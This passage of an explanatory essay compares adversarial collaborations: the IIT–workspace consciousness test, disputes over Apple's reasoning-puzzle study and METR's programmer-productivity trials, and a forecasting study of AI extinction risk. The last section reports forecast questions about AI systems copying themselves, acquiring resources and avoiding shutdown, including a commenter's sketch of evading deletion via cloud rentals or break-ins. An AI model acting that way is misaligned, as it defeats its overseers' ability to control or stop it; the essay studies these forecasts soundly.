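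IIT passed two of its predictions and failed one, but the failure was on a critical prediction and one of the passes was on a prediction that both sides had marked as non-critical, so the count alone doesn't show that IIT won. Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### How the two sides read it

In a statement published with the article, IIT's proponents wrote that the results "corroborate IIT's overall claim" that areas at the back of the cortex are sufficient for consciousness, and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor broadcasting is necessary. They thought the missing synchrony was quite possibly due to too few electrodes in the right place, since the researchers had only 12 in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, and objected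 that the consortium had relaxed the preregistered rule for choosing which electrodes to include.

The shortage of electrodes is a reasonable excuse, and Ferrante and colleagues mention it too. But the overall claim goes much further than the data. The prefrontal cortex did respond to the pictures, and nobody switched it off, so an experiment on people with both regions intact can't show that one of them would be enough for consciousness.

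Dehaene (2026) came to almost the opposite conclusion in a lecture at the Collège de France, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*. He argued that the short prefrontal burst was exactly what his theory had predicted, since it occurred even for irrelevant pictures and lasted equally long whether they were shown for half a second or 1.5 seconds. He said the second burst was "NOT a core prediction" and depended on where people were directing their attention. On his account, participants became aware of a picture, then started thinking about something else and did not notice it disappear.

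His condition was already in the 2023 protocol, which states that a burst is expected at the end "if this offset is consciously detected". Ferrante and colleagues reply that a picture giving way to a blank screen is an obvious change in what a person experiences, and that the workspace should have registered it somehow.

Dehaene has since tested his explanation in a study with Melloni and two others, whose results he presented in the lecture. Participants had to make a decision about a sound while the same kinds of pictures appeared and disappeared. If becoming conscious of a picture occupies the workspace, it should delay the response to the sound. The appearance of a picture caused a large delay, even when the picture was irrelevant, and its disappearance caused hardly any. This result makes his explanation more plausible, but mostly to people who already accept that consciousness is a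 bottleneck through which one thing passes at a time. A supporter of IIT can reply that people went on seeing the picture without being slowed.

He also thinks IIT passed the duration test too easily. Visual neurons keep responding to a picture even under general anaesthesia, so any physiologist would have expected sustained activity at the back of the cortex. A published reply from the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, adds that every picture in the study was clearly visible. The study therefore could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, and the workspace theory's most central predictions are about that comparison.

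That is a limitation, but Dehaene had endorsed the plan, which included a second experiment for this comparison. In it, a difficult video game distracts people so that they fail to notice some of the pictures. He showed a few results from the second experiment in February 2026, when only the first had been published.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Other researchers thought the contest should not have been presented as a test of IIT. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the manuscript for *Nature* in July 2023. According to The New York Times (2025), he found that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, posted that September with 124 signatories, which called IIT pseudoscience. The signatories complained that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental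 claims, and critics of IIT noted that it might imply that even plants are slightly conscious. The critics made their case at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and his colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

The signatories were right about the fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and that a theorist could respond to bad results by changing which brain regions the theory involves and keeping the core. Since this is also true of workspace theory, it can't be what makes IIT in particular pseudoscience. IIT's proponents also predicted a result and acknowledged that they had not found it, which is hard to reconcile with the label. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, writing in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), considered the charge unwarranted,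 but he was also dissatisfied with how IIT's supporters had defended the theory.

### Agreed failures and open theories

The two camps describe the main failures in the same way, although they disagree about almost everything else. Dehaene called the burst at the end "the prediction that did not work", and IIT's proponents wrote that the results had failed to confirm sustained synchrony. The experiment settled those points, at least for these pictures and measurements, though the synchrony result is more doubtful because there were too few electrodes.

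The experiment did not settle which theory is right. Each camp could blame an auxiliary assumption, such as where people direct their attention or which brain rhythm carries the signal, rather than the theory itself. Several predictions were not unique to either theory, as the psychologist Joel Snyder complained to The New York Times. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this for some of them. For example, supporters of other theories also expect sustained activity at the back of the cortex, so finding it does little to favour IIT over those theories.

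Koch's own position shows that the bet was much easier to settle than the dispute over IIT. He publicly conceded that nobody had found a clear signature of consciousness, but he remained one of IIT's spokesmen in the *Nature* article. These positions are consistent because a theory can be right even if the evidence for it wasn't clear by 2023.

The same two theories now face another joint test. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Koch and Tononi, describe planned experiments on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. IIT's proponents hope recordings from monkeys will cover the early visual areas much more densely than the 12 electrodes available in the human study.

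## Two AI disputes with no agreed test: puzzle solving and coding speed

The rival theorists of consciousness agreed in advance on what to measure. In 2025, two research groups published tests of AI that no opponent had helped design. Researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed completely at puzzles above a certain size, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Both reports set off long arguments, partly about questions that opponents would have had to settle before starting a joint study.

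### Apple's puzzles

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models perform as a problem gets bigger. Mathematics benchmarks don't suit this purpose because the problems may be in a model's training data and researchers can't make them harder in small steps. The Apple researchers therefore chose four puzzles that can be made any size.

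In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. Five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with someone else's agent only if the actor's own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

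The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Software checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models, with less text. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, almost always solved the puzzle with five disks but almost never with eight or more.

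Two of the results were stranger. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had most of its token budget left. When the researchers put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the model only had to follow it, but it still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches may be facing fundamental barriers. They acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) recount in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that critics of AI took Shojaee and colleagues' paper as proof that the models cannot reason at all, while defenders dismissed the experiment as flawed.

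### Which objections held

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out on 10 June 2025. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper's main objections were that some of the puzzles had no solution, that the answers were too long for the models to write, and that writing out every move is a poor test of reasoning.

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. Apple used a boat with three seats for every group of more than three pairs, and that boat can't get six or more pairs across, yet the models got zero for failing to do it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still have failed if those puzzles were excluded, because it also failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in eleven moves, and the model's moves were valid only up to about the fourth.

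Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated River Crossing with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. Four seats make this fairly easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. So the number of pairs is a bad measure of difficulty, which undermines any claim about the exact puzzle size at which reasoning fails. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) also treats solution length as only one of three things that make these puzzles hard for such models, along with the number of available moves and how local the effect of each move is.

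The objection about length was weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, both within the limit. Lawsen had assumed in an earlier version of the comment that a model must rewrite the whole list after every move, which would use up the budget by seven disks. Lawsen dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the revised comment, Lawsen grants that most models failed well before they could have run out of space, but argues that they chose to stop. One model wrote that the pattern continues, but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

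Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, giving it the current position each time. It still broke down at around eight disks, so long answers were not the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. The models never ran out of tokens, so the limit was not the main constraint there either.

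Lawsen's third objection is harder to judge. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. Nearly all the answers were correct, although there were few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but they may have remembered the program, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Apple had also already found that giving models the method didn't help. Apple was testing whether a model can carry out a method for hundreds of steps without a mistake, which is closer to reliability than to capability.

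Occasional slips don't fully explain the collapse, though. Suppose a model solves five disks 95% of the time and is equally likely to go wrong at every move. Eight disks take about 8.2 times as many moves, so it should solve them about 66% of the time (0.95^8.2). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far worse. It also made its first mistake within 50 moves on a twelve-disk puzzle, but after more than 100 on a ten-disk one. Something about the larger puzzles made each move more error-prone, even though the rule for choosing a move is the same.

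Except for the results on the impossible River Crossing puzzles, Apple's measurements are largely valid for the models it tested, but they don't establish fundamental barriers. All the scores come from models available in 2025, so they don't show at what puzzle size, if any, the models of late 2026 fail. In April 2026 METR reported early evidence that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to complete long tasks. However, a coding agent can run its program and check the result, while Apple's models had to write out their moves unaided.

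### A trial of experienced programmers

METR's dispute was about whether AI helps people who are already good at their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

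The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens, which let METR check whether they had followed the rules.

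They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR wanted to estimate

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction. The economists expected a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). That figure is corrected for task difficulty. The raw gap was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts.

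After the study, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They misjudged its effect even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer (the correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6).

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and the AI was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The evidence for each explanation is only suggestive, because splitting the work of 16 people into subgroups leaves little data in each.

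Defenders of AI tools objected that many of the programmers were new to Cursor. More than half were, but those with experience slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A better objection, which the paper also raises, is that the participants were unusual. People working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might become much faster with AI tools. In a later post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) warned that people might take the result to mean that AI tools are not generally useful.

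### The follow-up that lost its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The estimates now pointed towards AI saving time, but neither was clearly different from zero:

| Participants | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
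|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. If people submit the tasks on which AI saves 5% of their time and hold back those on which it saves 90%, the trial will show a saving of 5%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while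 an agent was busy, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than the estimates, but says the data are very weak evidence of how much larger. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, correctly objected when people online began to announce that METR had now found an 18% boost. That figure comes from ten people, and the interval includes a slowdown. It would be just as wrong to keep quoting the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI tools in general, because it describes tools from early 2025, and METR believes programmers were getting more out of AI a year later.

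There is also a bias in the other direction. *Cyborg evals* argues that programmers who depend on AI are now slower without it than programmers were before AI existed. Comparing AI-assisted programmers with these programmers working without AI would exaggerate how much speed AI has added since then, even if it correctly measured how much they would lose by giving it up today.

### Newer estimates, and what they measure

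In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% as of March 2025. At that time, METR was running a trial in which people felt faster with AI but were actually slower. Both results could be correct, because the survey covered different workers and asked about value as well as speed. Still, METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as respondents reported.

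Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Imagine an analyst who used to draw one chart a day by hand and now has AI draw twenty. She produces the twenty charts much faster than she could by hand, but most of them were not worth drawing before. METR (2026) separates the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain in the value of their work, and the gain on the tasks they do now. It expects the first to be the smallest and the last to be the largest. Two people could therefore agree on what happened and still report very different benefits from AI.

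Counting code doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that this increase implies its researchers had become more than twice as productive. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which programmers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

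METR has also compared one AI model with another, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned a model and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

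*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a broader estimate, for a whole company. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

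### What an opponent could have changed

An opponent who expected the models to succeed would probably have caught several of Apple's mistakes before the first run. They had a reason to check whether six pairs can cross in a boat with three seats. They might also have noticed that the instructions for the block puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which can be extremely hard to find, while the software accepted any valid one. The two sides could have agreed to ask for both a list of moves and a program, and written down what it would mean if a model got only the program right.

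They would still have disagreed about what reasoning is. Some people think it includes following a known procedure to the end, so for them the failure at eight disks counts against the models. Others will say that plenty of intelligent people would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim, and more puzzle results won't settle it. Opponents could have kept it out of the experiment by predicting scores without using the word "reasoning".

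METR had done some of what an adversarial collaboration requires. It recorded the forecasts in advance, so neither the programmers nor the experts could later say that they had expected a slowdown. But nobody had agreed which other programmers the result would apply to, or for how long. An enthusiast and a sceptic could have settled that beforehand, for instance by limiting the claim to named tools and to people who know their projects well. That would have prevented much of the argument over whether the trial showed AI tools to be useless, though it wouldn't have narrowed the confidence interval.

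In the second trial, METR could have kept the higher pay and asked programmers to submit every task on their list. But it could not have made them accept those terms, and some would still have refused. By early 2026, the programmers with the most to lose from working without AI were the least likely to do so, and their results would have mattered most to the dispute.

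## Eight weeks of structured argument about AI risk

Two years before the arguments over Apple's puzzles and METR's trial, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together people who disagreed about whether AI will destroy humanity. It asked them to look for questions whose answers would change their minds.

The disagreement had shown up in a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalist forecasters with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Critics said that the participants had not spent enough time on the subject, and that the tournament had lacked people who could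 make the case for AI risk well.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which ran through April and May 2023. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. The institute also recruited eleven concerned people, whom it expected to put the probability above 10%. It found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

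The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading essays that argue for the risk. Participants then debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and intervened when forum discussions turned combative. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of the most promising, and an hour on each of four.

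By the end, the sceptics' median forecast of a catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes were partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

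*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". The 2024 report used the phrase "potential and pitfalls" instead.

### Understanding the other side

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. One was that the two groups had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Both sides listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence for the danger as arguments for the sceptics' position. Both also listed the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) as an argument for the concerned group's position.

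The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out at least the first one, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed the omission.

The report calls its evidence against this explanation "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can summarize an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The study also had no comparison group that made the same forecasts twice without debating. Still, it is hard to argue that the sceptics just hadn't heard the arguments.

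### Scoring a crux

Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, the researchers needed to measure how much the answer to a question would matter to someone. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. Each participant estimated the probability of C, and the probability of U if C happened. The researchers worked out the probability of U if C did not happen, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones:

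P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

In the report's example, a concerned participant gives the catastrophe a 25% chance. She gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, and would lower her estimate of the catastrophe to 6.2% if it did. She must therefore raise her estimate to (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) / 0.8 = 29.7% if the crux doesn't happen.

One sceptic discovered this rule during the project, after guessing that events over the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realized that this meant the forecast was already too low, and raised it tenfold. The rule also limits how much sceptics can expect any crux to change their forecasts. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, believe they have more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%.

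Value of information is the amount a participant expects to learn from the answer. It uses a logarithmic score, in which forecasters receive the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If someone moves from probability p to a better-informed probability q, the expected improvement in the score is

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

Value of information is the average of this improvement over the two answers:

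P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

With base-10 logarithms, the move from 25% to 6.2% is worth 0.0536 and the move to 29.7% is worth 0.0025. The crux is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to her. The crux is worth about 5% of that, even though one of the answers would cut her estimate by three-quarters.

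The best crux on the list was about this good or better for at least half of the concerned participants. The median sceptic's best crux was worth 9.5% of the maximum, but the maximum is tiny for someone who is already nearly certain.

Many popular questions had no value, meaning that the answer would not change a participant's forecast of the catastrophe. In *adversarial-collab*, the data and code published by the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic with the alias Eve puts the chance of the AI-assisted cyberattacks described in one question at 15%, and the chance of the catastrophe at 3% whether or not they happen. Six questions had no value to the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Poor wording may explain some of the zeros. Both groups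 cared whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, but the question about this required only four peer-reviewed examples, which one concerned participant thought would be easy to produce.

### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

A question can inform both sides without reducing their disagreement. Value of discrimination therefore measures how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. For forecasts a and b, the researchers measured disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a). If the value of discrimination is negative, the disagreement should grow on average.

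The best shared crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. There were 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant, and for 49 of those pairs this was the best crux on the list. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair in the middle of the ranking:

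| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

To weight the two outcomes, the researchers took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives a 22.2% chance that METR finds the abilities. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The reduction is 5.35% on the logarithmic measure.

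If METR did find the abilities, Yael and Blake would be further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. The gap is expected to narrow because years may pass without METR finding them, which would make Yael less worried.

There is also a mathematical reason why the number is so small. Suppose two people give a crux the same probability c. Their forecasts are now a and b, with a the higher. They would become a₁ and b₁ if the crux happened, and a₀ and b₀ if it didn't. As long as the first person stays above the second in both cases, the expected gap is

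c(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c)(a₀ − b₀) = [c a₁ + (1 − c) a₀] − [c b₁ + (1 − c) b₀] = a − b.

The last step uses the rule that each person's possible later forecasts must average to their present one, so the expected gap equals the current gap. If the person with the higher forecast ended up with the lower one in one of the cases, the expected gap would be larger. Two people can expect a crux to bring them closer together only if they disagree about how likely it is.

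Blake and Yael disagree about that, but not by enough. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probability of 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 using Blake's 15%, because Blake thinks Yael will probably turn out to have worried too much. The 5% figure is a compromise between the two views.

A much better crux is possible in principle. In the report's invented example, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and lower it to below 1% if it didn't. Alice puts the chance of that growth at 1% and Bob puts it at 44%. By 2030 they would agree almost completely, whether or not the growth happened. The participants spent eight weeks looking for such a question and did not find one.

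### Longer horizons and different starting points

If events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement, the groups might differ about what happens later. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median answer was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

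The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being, in each case because of AI. Over a thousand years the two groups came much closer together:

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
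| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

This suggests that part of the dispute is about timing. But the groups are also closer on the wider question because it includes outcomes that the sceptics always found more plausible. On whether a powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was about 0.02% and the other group's was 12%. That difference comes from disagreement about whether advanced systems would develop goals that lead them to kill people and how hard it is to kill everyone, not from the choice of time horizon.

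The last explanation was that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics said extinction would require a long chain of unlikely events, and concerned participants said the same about survival. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Each side therefore thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

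The two groups also trusted different people. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to give extinction at least a 5% chance. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic found that second question uninformative. One sceptic wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and so was not sure whether to follow them if they changed their minds. The question was also expected to increase the disagreement, because the researchers most likely won't change their minds, which would make concerned participants slightly more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

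This explanation has the weakest evidence because it rests mainly on what participants wrote in comments and surveys. The report describes the concerned group as more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's post, one reader objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects. If they do so only about AI, it could be special pleading for a conclusion they already hold. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, however they usually reason.

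### The wording and the participants

Some questions were hard to interpret. A commenter on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's post found the focus on extinction misleading, because they considered it perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The report partly addresses this objection with a question about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100. The two groups' medians were 1% and 32%, so the gap was still very large.

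The same commenter asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems, or gradually merged with them. This uncertainty makes the 405-year difference in dates hard to interpret. Another commenter asked what counts as an AI avoiding shutdown. The AI might only have to rent space from several cloud providers and restart any copy that someone deletes, or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which is far harder. This ambiguity affects the best shared crux, and nobody in that discussion answered the question.

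Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same words. A sceptic might imagine a system that only technically meets the criteria, while a concerned participant imagines one that defies a government. They might then report different reactions even if they would react alike to the same event.

The answers were not very stable either. One question asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters within three years, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour. The second figure is lower than the group's starting forecast, so the disasters raised the forecast at first but lowered it after more thought. One participant gave 90% and another 6%.

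The choice of participants provoked the longest argument. One reader, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament but not on this project, thought that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably weaker than its supporters believe. A participant replied that the institute had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed, that their records came from geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several of the concerned group had records as good or better. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics answered that the sceptics' failure to change their estimates was still informative, since they could have found holes in their own thinking and raised those estimates by a few points. The superforecaster also pointed out that nobody had selected the superforecasters for scepticism in 2022,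 and they had not changed their estimates then either.

The superforecaster has the stronger case in this exchange, but only for the claim that the arguments don't persuade most people with this background. That doesn't show that these people are good judges of events 77 years away, and there is no evidence that anyone is. Both groups were also small, and the institute had chosen them for their views, so we can't generalise from their medians to all sceptics or AI safety researchers.

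### How the near-term forecasts have fared

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, but there is already some evidence about who forecasts AI progress better. The institute has scored the near-term questions from its 2022 tournament. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

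These averages show that both groups expected too little progress, superforecasters more so. They don't fully measure accuracy, because they leave out events that didn't happen. Someone who gave every possible advance a 100% chance would have scored perfectly on this measure.

The sceptics sometimes expected more of AI than the concerned group did. One of the 2023 cruxes was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a short list of famous, then unsolved mathematical problems. The sceptics' median was 20% and the concerned group's was 10%. The answer made little difference to either group's forecast of the catastrophe. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%.

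Another crux was whether AI would out-forecast a team of ten superforecasters by 2030, and the evidence so far is mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that the best human forecasters on the website Metaculus were still ahead of individual bots in May. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, start-up founders describe large profits from letting AI trade on prediction markets, but trading for profit is a different test from answering the same hundred questions as a human team.

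The record on near-term progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous. People who expected too little progress over the past few years may also expect too little over the next few decades, and a median date of 2450 for the displacement of humans now looks harder to defend. Someone who was sceptical mainly because of timing should probably be more worried about the catastrophe than in 2023.

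The record provides much less evidence about the sceptics' other arguments. Fast progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI systems will want to harm people, that they could kill everyone, or that governments would fail to stop them. Both groups already expected very capable AI this century, yet their probabilities for the catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. People can also agree about the near term, as some opponents later did in a joint statement, without agreeing any more about what happens by 2100. Evidence about how AI systems behave when they have the chance to do harm would bear on the dispute more directly, and the METR question was the participants' best attempt to specify such evidence.

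## A joint statement on unreliable agents, and the tests that followed

The forecasters who argued about AI risk in 2023 found that events before 2030 explained little of their disagreement. Two years later, two groups of writers with very different expectations of AI found something similar and published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI agents might still be unreliable at simple errands in 2029.

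### Two views of the future

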